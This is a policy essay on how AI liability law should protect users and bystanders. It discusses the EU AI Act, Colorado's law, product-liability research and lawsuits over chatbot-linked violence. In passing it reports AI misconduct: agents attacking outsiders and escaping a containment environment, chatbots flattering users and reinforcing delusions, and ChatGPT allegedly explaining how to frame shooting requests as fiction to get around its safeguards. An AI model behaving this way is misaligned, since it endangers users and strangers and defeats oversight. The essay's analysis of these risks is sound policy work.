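A model's training compute is also the same wherever it is used. A frontier model that summarises meeting notes inside one company has the same training compute as a copy that sends payment demands to the public. Developers therefore have to make the same disclosures about both, although only the second could frighten someone into paying rent that another person owes.

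Defenders of capability tiers can answer that these laws were meant only for catastrophes, and that fraud law, product liability and consumer protection deal with the rest. That answer is incomplete, because most of those other laws apply only after the harm and so don't work well for strangers.

### What a purpose reveals

Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system called MiDAS helped Michigan's unemployment agency accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. When the state later reviewed some 22,000 accusations that the system had generated without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. By then, the agency had seized many people's wages and tax refunds. MiDAS was a simple program by today's standards, and no capability tier would have covered it. But anyone who knew its purpose could have predicted who was in danger and what they might lose.

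The main argument for application tiers is that who bears the risk depends on how a system is used. A system that ranks CVs endangers job applicants, and one that scores borrowers endangers people who need loans. A regulator who knows the use can therefore choose a suitable test, such as comparing how often equally qualified men and women get interviews. An application rule can also bind the operator, who often knows much more than the developer about the people a system will affect.

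Under the EU AI Act, a system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or medical device, or if its purpose falls into one of eight areas. These are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A provider may exempt a system that only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

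The Act also gives criteria for adding purposes to this list. The Commission must consider how many people a system could harm, whether they can realistically opt out, whether their age, knowledge or economic position puts them at a disadvantage, and whether a bad result is easy to reverse. Most of these criteria are also part of the exposure pattern. In effect, lawmakers have already worked out who is exposed and turned the answers into a list of purposes, so each company doesn't have to. That makes the law much easier to follow, but a new danger to outsiders remains uncovered until someone amends the list.

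### What affected persons get

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Operators have several further duties that directly benefit the people affected. An operator must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and an employer must tell workers before using one on them. Someone who suffers a serious legal or similar effect from such a decision can demand that the operator explain the system's role in it.

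Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm each group might suffer before they first use it. This is close to what an exposure rule would require, but the operator has to do it only if the system's purpose is already on the list.

Most of these protections are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed on 7 May to delay them until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AI Central (2026) reports that the technical standards weren't ready, and that the deal nearly collapsed because Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to exempt the regulated products from the Act entirely. The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025.

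The EU AI Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear which events count. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Act also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market, which could leave out some of the tests in which agents have attacked outsiders.

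### Private users and unlisted purposes

Private users are not operators under the Act, so a man who has an AI agent dig up and publish his neighbour's past has none of an operator's duties, although the neighbour may suffer more than a rejected job applicant. The exemption is reasonable because regulators can't inspect what millions of people do at home without invading their privacy, and the neighbour may be able to sue for harassment. Putting the duty on whoever supplies the tool is more practical. The May deal does this in one case, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

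The EU's list of high-risk purposes also has gaps. It includes credit scoring but not debt collection, so the letting agency's payment agent would probably not be high-risk, and the agency would not have to assess how often it threatens the wrong person. A separate rule in the Act would have helped Laura Mack, the tenant who unknowingly negotiated with an AI agent. Companies must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty depends on who comes into contact with the system, not on its power or purpose. But it would not stop the payment agent from sending a demand to a woman who owes nothing.

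General-purpose agents are the hardest systems to regulate with application lists. The same agent might sort a company's invoices one day and rank its job applicants the next. A company that repurposes such an agent for hiring takes on a provider's duties under the EU's law, but the manager who gives the instruction may not know that. An agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with its task, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

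Colorado tried to write the first broad US law regulating AI by application. Its 2024 act covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, health care, insurance, legal services and essential government services. It would have required developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most operators to assess their systems every year. The act protected "consumers", which it defined as all Colorado residents, so it covered applicants who weren't customers.

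Businesses complained about the cost, and the legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. Operators must instead disclose that they are using such a system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. People keep some rights, but they will mostly use them after a bad decision. Michigan's experience suggests that redress can then be slow, since many of the people MiDAS accused spent years getting their money back.

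### How close the two come to exposure

A capability tier is a good substitute for an exposure tier when nearly everyone is exposed, as in an epidemic, because it then hardly matters which group a victim belongs to. It also works fairly well for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can reach more outsiders. It is a poor substitute for harms such as faked images and wrong payment demands, which affect strangers one at a time and don't require a frontier model.

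An application tier works best for affected persons, largely because lawmakers chose the purposes with them in mind. It does much less for people who aren't the subject of a decision, such as a woman whose voice is faked in a fraudulent call. It doesn't always protect users either. Companion chatbots are not on the EU's high-risk list, so a 14-year-old who talks to one every night gains little from an application tier or a capability tier. California needed a separate law, SB 243, to protect such users. It covers chatbots used for companionship and adds extra duties toward children.

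Lawmakers can combine the tiers in other ways, but each condition they add excludes some victims. Rhode Island's bill had both a compute threshold and a victim test, so it would have covered a stranger only if the model that hurt her met the threshold.

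## Do price, information and consent protect users?

Rhode Island's bill left users out. That is defensible if users know roughly how a system could hurt them and can either bargain for a safer one or stop using it. Otherwise, they are much closer to bystanders, and the case for lighter duties toward them weakens.

### Buyers who see a quarter of the harm

In Shavell's example of a $100 product, a $5 precaution cuts the average harm from $12 to $4, so informed buyers who bear the harm will pay for it. If they noticed only a quarter of the harm, the precaution would seem to save them just $2, and they would not pay for it.

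| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $105 |
| Harm the buyer expects | $3 | $1 |
| Cost as the buyer sees it | $103 | $106 |
| True cost to the buyer | $112 | $109 |

The buyer refuses the precaution and is $3 worse off on average.

Better information helps only if it makes buyers notice enough of the harm. The precaution costs $5 and prevents $8 of harm, so buyers will pay for it only if they notice more than five eighths of the harm. If a campaign raised the share they notice from a quarter to a half, the more dangerous product would seem to cost them $106 in total and the safer one $107, so they would still choose the more dangerous one.

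Buyers also need to know which product is safer. Someone who has heard that chatbots make mistakes, but can't tell which one makes fewer, has to choose by price and sales pitch.

### Does the market already make products safe?

Economists and lawyers have long debated how well buyers protect themselves from ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compared the benefits of letting injured customers sue with the costs. They argued that lawsuits should be credited only with the safety they add beyond what market pressure and regulation would produce anyway, and that this may be very little for many widely sold products.

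Market pressure can be severe. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla lost 90% of its juice sales after an outbreak of *E. coli*. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Buyers react to how dangerous they believe a product is, which isn't always how dangerous it actually is.

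The statistical studies that Polinsky and Shavell reviewed found little sign that lawsuits added safety:

- Makers of small aircraft paid about nine times as much for liability claims and legal defence in 1986 as in 1976, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before.
- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217 a year within a decade, while the vaccine stayed the same.
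- A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable benefit from product liability. Its case studies suggested that lawsuits had sometimes hastened safety improvements but had never been necessary for them.

Lawsuits are also expensive. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Consumers pay for this through higher prices, which can discourage them from buying useful products.

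The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that none of these studies examined a world without lawsuits. The studies measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to strict liability, so they can't show how safe products would be if injured customers had no claim at all. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. A buyer of a small plane has a strong reason to check that it is safe, and biology limits how far a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine.

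Goldberg and Zipursky also pointed out that buyers react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can alert journalists and regulators to such dangers, so market pressure and regulation might both weaken if people couldn't sue. Goldberg and Zipursky thought a person wrongfully injured by a manufacturer should be able to hold it to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

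In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) said they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had cited no study showing that product liability reduced accidents, and had ignored its costs. They compared the liability system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

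Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence can't support removing customers' claims altogether. But Polinsky and Shavell make a good case that stronger claims don't always make products safer. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts may be biased against new kinds of risk, which could discourage a new product even if it is safer overall than the one it replaces. This could also happen to an AI chatbot that gives better medical advice than the websites people used before but makes stranger mistakes.

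Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on conditions that AI products only partly meet. They expect market pressure to be weak when harms are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. A contaminated capsule kills within hours and makes the news, but a person who slowly loses touch with friends while talking to a chatbot may never connect the two. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest that courts should be less willing to hold a manufacturer liable if consumers probably know the risk, if safety regulation is strong, and if the victim has insurance. Chatbots get plenty of press attention, which helps consumers learn about the risks. But most American safety rules for chatbots are new or cover only some uses, and few people are insured against bad advice.

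None of this helps strangers, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. Exxon's revenue, for example, rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

### What AI users notice

Recent experiments suggest that users miss much of the harm. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI model had written the rest, and physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell who had written an answer. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were willing to follow them. However, they were judging written answers, not treating themselves, so some might have checked further before acting.

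Users can also fail to benefit from a model that can identify the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British participants descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and what to do. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may prompt users with better questions. But a buyer who knew only the 94.9% figure would have greatly overestimated how much the product would help her.

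Flattery is a harder problem, because users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Market pressure would therefore favour flattering models, even though they left users worse off, at least if making up was the right thing to do.

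Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Users in its trials had liked the new version, although some expert testers thought it seemed off. The company withdrew the update within days, after public complaints. Polinsky and Shavell could fairly count this as a success for market pressure, but the pressure worked because the flattery was so crude that people joked about it, and a subtler version might have stayed in use.

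In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with more potential for such distortion more favourably. Ratings often fell when users seemed to have acted on the model's advice, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. So some users learn that the model misled them only after they have acted, and others don't learn it at all.

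The evidence on dependence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. Loneliness may therefore have caused the heavy use, rather than the other way round.

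Together, these studies make it hard to believe that ordinary users notice most of the harm, but they don't show what fraction users notice, which is the number that matters in the table.

### Clicking "accept"

Consent could still justify lighter duties if users read and understood the terms they accept. The best evidence predates today's chatbots, but there is little reason to think that people now read terms more carefully. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Nearly all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

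In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Economists sometimes argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone, because a company that wants their business must offer decent terms to all, but this is probably too few readers to influence a seller.

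Space passengers at least receive a specific written warning about the risk before they sign. AI companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, but usually in a short line on the screen that doesn't include how often errors occur or which answers to doubt. Such a warning may not move anyone past the five-eighths mark.

### The case for contracts

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy who later advised the White House on AI, thinks contracts could still allocate most of the risk. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that companies and their customers are usually better at dividing foreseeable risks between themselves than judges and juries are. He compares lawsuits to a casino, in which a few lucky claimants win a great deal.

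Under his proposal, AI systems would negotiate the contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with one representing the developer and another the customer. A florist who automates routine paperwork might get a promise that the developer will cover millions of dollars of losses beyond the florist's own insurance. A hospital would get less generous terms because more could go wrong. Cloud computing companies already make such promises to customers with low-risk uses. In exchange for taking part, developers would get protection from lawsuits.

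Ball accepts that contracts need some support from the law. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to publish basic facts about how they trained and tested their models. He hopes independent evaluators would tell customers which models suit which jobs. He excludes catastrophic risks, which he thinks need other arrangements.

He also acknowledges that consumers have "little to no power to negotiate" today's software terms, which is the main weakness of the plan for individuals. An AI negotiator would read the terms for a user, but it couldn't make a developer offer better ones to someone with no alternative. The developer might also have built the negotiator.

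A reader who commented on the essay in Hyperdimensional pointed out that the terms people will accept depend on what they could claim without a contract. The reader was writing about bystanders, who have signed nothing, but the point also applies to users. Suppose a customer could expect to recover $50 by suing over a certain kind of failure. She has no reason to accept a contract that pays her $10 instead, unless it comes with a lower price. But if the law first protects the developer from lawsuits, $10 is better than nothing, so the minimum terms would matter more than the negotiation.

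Ball replied that contracts can include compensation for third parties and that safety advocates worry too much about harm to truly uninvolved people. He suspects such harm is relatively rare. The incident reports that Li and colleagues analysed suggest otherwise for generative AI, although reports are a poor guide to frequency. Another commenter, who wants developers to be liable to third parties, was "basically fine" with contracts handling harms to users. So people who disagree strongly about bystanders can agree to let contracts handle harms to users, but they may be conceding this too quickly if users can neither judge the risk nor change the terms.

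### What developers let users risk

AI companies have also written their own rules on how far a user may take risks. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of the character and conduct it wants from the model. In the January 2026 version, one factor in deciding whether to help is whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude is supposed to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. A climber planning a dangerous solo route should therefore get advice instead of a refusal.

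OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), similarly aim to maximise users' autonomy where this is "safe and feasible". They describe a request for self-harm instructions as a direct conflict between empowering a user and preventing harm. OpenAI's rules start from following the user's instructions and then list the kinds of request that call for a refusal or a limited, safer answer, whereas Anthropic's leave more to the model's judgment in each case.

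Anthropic and OpenAI both limit autonomy where consent is most doubtful. Anthropic's rules require Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business running the chatbot instructs it otherwise. Under the same rules, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the user would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's rules prohibit its models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, and in December 2025 the company added principles for teenage users that put safety ahead of other goals.

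These are small-scale exposure rules, because they treat the same dangerous advice as more acceptable if only the person asking could get hurt. They make sense for climbers, who usually know that mountains are dangerous. They give less guidance on risks that come from the chatbot itself, such as flattery, because a user can't consent to a distortion she hasn't noticed. The rules also give users no legal claim when a model breaks them, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always behave as the company intends.

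### Businesses are better placed than individuals

Unlike an individual user, a business that operates an AI system can often test a model on a thousand old cases, hire a lawyer to read the contract and threaten to take a large account elsewhere. Since 2023, OpenAI has promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over its models' output, but that promise did not cover people with personal subscriptions. Its consumer terms have capped its total liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, though courts don't always enforce such caps.

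Professional experience does not by itself ensure that users judge an AI tool correctly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 skilled programmers on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Their employers could have discovered this by timing the work. AI tools have improved greatly since the study, so the slowdown is out of date, but users may still misjudge the tools' effect, since these programmers knew their work well and still got the direction wrong.

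The size of the business also matters. A hospital chain can negotiate, but a letting agency with four employees accepts standard terms on a web page. A law that gave all operators lighter protection would treat the agency as if it had the hospital's lawyers. It would be better to reduce the developer's duties only toward customers who have real access to test results and some say over the terms. Even then, the hospital or agency will bargain mainly over its own losses, so its contract is no reason to relax duties toward patients or the woman who gets the wrong payment demand.

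### A study that could settle the question

Nobody has measured how much of the potential harm users take into account when they choose an AI product. To find out, researchers could offer people a real choice between an ordinary assistant and a more expensive version that makes fewer errors. They would show a random half how often each version fails and what losses those failures typically cause. They would then follow everyone for at least six months and record actual losses, such as wasted money, missed bills and bad decisions, as well as who switched versions and who regretted their choice.

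If people in both groups chose the safer version whenever it was worth the money, users would need little extra protection from the law. If only the informed group did, a duty to publish comparable failure rates might be enough. If neither group did, the case for regulating the product itself would be much stronger. The study should include both small and large businesses, since the results may well differ between them.

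Rare harms would be the hardest to study. If a safer version halved a harm that affects one person in a thousand, researchers would need about 47,000 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is impractical without a developer's help. They also couldn't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to the more dangerous version.

Such a study also wouldn't resolve the dispute between Polinsky and Shavell and their critics, because it wouldn't show how developers behave when nobody can sue them. Researchers normally investigate that by comparing states with different laws. But AI companies usually release the same model nationwide, so users in a state with weak liability law may benefit from lawsuits that only people in other states can bring.

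## Can regulators tell in advance who will be exposed?

Even if lawmakers agreed on how much protection users and bystanders deserve, regulators would need to work out in advance whom a system can harm in order to assign it to an exposure tier. Launch regulators can do this because they know a rocket's flight path and roughly how many people live under it. This is harder for AI systems because one model can do thousands of jobs, an operator can change an agent's settings in a minute, and a user can become a danger to other people.

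Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated advance classifications can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people are using a system. Tran writes about harm to third parties, especially across borders, and wants more attention to compensating them afterwards. The argument is serious, but it applies as much to the EU's application tiers as to exposure tiers. An official may also be able to tell who is exposed without predicting how a system will fail, for example by knowing that a payment agent can write to strangers.

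### One model, many exposure patterns

Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an open model from an American developer such as Meta. Bad advice from the chatbot would endanger users the developer does not know about. A second company could use the same model to screen loan applicants, who are affected persons. A third could use it to summarise its own meetings, which puts hardly anyone outside the company at risk.

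A regulator who had to give the model one exposure class could base it on the most dangerous use, but then the company that summarises meetings would take on duties meant for lenders. Basing it on the typical use would leave the loan applicants without protection. Meta couldn't help much, because it doesn't know what most people do with the models they download.

### An agent with new permissions

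Who is exposed can change quickly, as with the letting agency's payment agent. Suppose the agency gives the agent little freedom at first and more as staff come to trust it.

| What the agent may do | Whom a mistake can reach |
|---|---|
| Draft messages for staff to check and send | Mostly the agency and its landlords |
| Send messages to tenants on the agency's list | Tenants as well |
| Search for addresses and write to anyone it finds | Strangers who share a tenant's name |
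| Report unpaid debts to credit agencies | The same strangers, who may now be refused loans |

The model and the purpose are the same in every row. An inspector who visited while staff still checked each draft would reasonably put the agent in the lowest class, but that class could be wrong by the afternoon if staff stopped checking. Laura Mack was the tenant whose rent extension turned out to be worthless. If the agent had only been able to draft emails, an employee would have had a chance to stop the offer before Mack relied on it.

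A list of permissions can also understate an agent's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

### When the user becomes the danger

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

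Less than three weeks later, Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. The suit over Adams's death is among the coordinated cases in San Francisco. OpenAI wanted the federal suit put on hold for the Adams suit, but Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal (2026). Both suits claim strict liability and negligence. An official who had classified the chatbot as a danger only to its users would have accounted for the risk to Soelberg but not to his mother.

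The largest group of lawsuits follows a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes what the victims' lawyers say happened beforehand. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but OpenAI didn't do so. It banned the account, and she opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

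The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. Both groups accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The September plaintiffs also allege that executives responsible for public relations overruled the investigators, which OpenAI says is false. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province has also sued, after OpenAI refused to give it the chat history. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

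OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing in part that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. She described a central issue as how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" (quoted in The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). On that description, the shooter was among the users whom laws such as California's SB 243 are designed above all to protect.

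Other cases are at earlier stages. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and she has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation, Bond reports. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

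One plaintiff went to court before the violence she feared. She said her former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan attacks on her. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

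These people were bystanders in the ordinary sense, but a strict definition could exclude many of them. Adams lived with her son, so she might have met even General Electric's test, which requires a bystander to be present where someone used the product. The students in Tumbler Ridge would not have met it if the shooter used the product only at home.

### A duty to warn

American law doesn't usually require anyone to warn a stranger about what another person might do. Psychotherapists are the best-known exception. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

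OpenAI denies that it owes a similar duty, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). In the Florida case, it also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while a company sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. But OpenAI had staff whose job was to assess threats, and it could cut off the user's access, while a therapist has no similar control over a patient's weapons or plans.

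Privacy is a stronger objection, because even an accurate detector would report many innocent people. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users were planning an attack, and a detector caught 72 of them but also flagged one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 8,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real plan. Police visits could frighten thousands, and some users in distress might stop confiding in anyone.

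This objection is much weaker once trained staff have read a conversation and found the threat credible, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say happened. A duty limited to such cases would produce far fewer false reports. But it would give companies a reason not to read flagged conversations, just as liability can give developers a reason not to test, so lawmakers would also need to require the review.

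OpenAI's stated policy is already to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the dispute is partly over who sets the standard and whether victims can sue when the company doesn't meet it. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only the people who profit from the technology are checking its safety systems.

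If ChatGPT helped to plan an attack, the victims can complain about what the product did as well as the company's failure to warn. The Canadian Press cites reports in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

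According to IT之家, OpenAI also says that after several safety messages she complained about the new version, said she would use other AI tools, and then cut her ChatGPT use by over 90%. If so, its safeguards may have moved part of the danger to another company's system. A duty that covered only the largest chatbots would miss users who switched to smaller ones.

A change of role also matters more for some safeguards than for others. A chatbot that stops reinforcing delusions protects both the user and the people around him, so its designers don't need to know which of them is in danger. Reporting a user to the police protects other people but takes away some of the user's privacy, so someone has to judge whom he threatens before deciding whether to report him.

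### Tools that ask who is affected

Regulators could start from a framework published by the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes AI systems under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. The first heading covers who uses the system, who else it affects, and whether people have a choice about it, which are three of the main facts in an exposure pattern.

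The OECD framework separates AI "in the lab" from AI "in the field". Only three of its five headings (data, model and task) apply before deployment, while all five apply once the system is in use. So the OECD had already concluded that an assessor can't say much about the people affected without considering a particular use.

When the OECD (2022) tested the framework on real systems, respondents gave more consistent answers about specific applications than about general ones. They also found it easier to classify the people affected and the economic context than the technical features, which often required information that companies hadn't published. That is encouraging for exposure tiers, since an outsider often doesn't need to know how a bank's scoring model works to tell that customers can't opt out of it. But respondents can agree and still be wrong, and the survey didn't follow the systems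 to see whom they later harmed.

The wording of the questions matters too. A draft from the OECD (2021) asked whether *users* could opt out of a system or challenge its output. The payment agent's user is the landlord, so the question, read literally, would overlook the woman who receives the wrong demand. The final version lists "optionality and redress" as a separate criterion, but still leaves governments to decide which duties should follow from the answers.

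*AI Harmonics* proposes rating harm from the viewpoint of those who suffer it, because companies' own assessments tend to focus on risks to the company. People outside the company, such as affected users, community representatives and experts, would order harms by severity without giving them exact scores. A formula related to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, then measures how concentrated each kind of harm is at particular levels of severity. In a trial on a public collection of incidents, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the ranking changed little when the researchers added errors to the ratings.

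Curators of one incident database often gave the same event different severity scores, a problem that ranking avoids. Ranking can also help a regulator decide which harms to tackle first, but it relies on incidents that have already happened, so it can't predict who will be exposed to a new system. In the trial, the ratings came from people who annotated incident reports, who were not necessarily the people described in them.

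### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts who is vulnerable. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the spread of the others' answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. This study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those recruited, 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about.

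AI users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees whom AI systems affect) received median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Developers mostly received 3 to 4, and companies that supply computing power or data mostly received 2. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility on most risks, while affected stakeholders scored 2 to 3.

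The experts agreed most about extremes. They reached the study's threshold for consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. A regulator could therefore expect experts to agree on the clearest cases and disagree about those in the middle, where the boundary between two tiers would often lie.

The study is better evidence about who should have duties than about whether anyone can classify a system. Its experts rated broad categories such as fraud, while a regulator would have to judge one company's payment agent. Its definition of vulnerability also combines how much contact a group has with AI and how badly a failure would hurt that group, so a rating of 5 could reflect either. The panel was 79% European or North American, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The study describes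 disagreement about exposure as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it.

### Counting victims in incident databases

Records of past incidents should be evidence of who will be exposed, but they conflict. One difficulty is sorting the victims. Richards and colleagues sorted the victims in their entries from the AI Incident Database into eight groups and allowed an incident to count in several. A scam aimed at elderly people, for example, could count as harm to both the public and vulnerable individuals, so the groups don't divide victims neatly into users and bystanders.

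Li and colleagues found that generative AI mostly harms people other than the user. Two researchers read each of the 499 incidents in their study and recorded up to two groups of victims. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for AI in general, but they used language models to sort the incidents. Some of the difference may therefore come from the method and not from generative AI. Li and colleagues also cite research on speech generators that found most harm fell on people who hadn't used them, which fits the pattern of faked voices in fraudulent calls.

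Coding rules can hide the distinction. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded only the type of victim most directly harmed, such as an individual, a group, an organisation or society. Soelberg and his mother would both be coded as "individuals", so neither entry would help a regulator learn whether chatbots endanger mainly their users or the people around them.

Child victims can also look much more or less common depending on which database a researcher uses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents that harmed children or could plausibly have done so. The OECD's incident monitor supplied 86% of them and the AI Incident Database less than 4%. Li and colleagues had left the OECD's monitor out of their study because it is compiled by software and defines incidents more broadly.

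All these collections depend heavily on what journalists and volunteers notice. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her can't report it. The databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, and the study of children also counted credible risks of harm. Both choices make sense for studying dangers, but they mean some recorded "victims" may not have been harmed.

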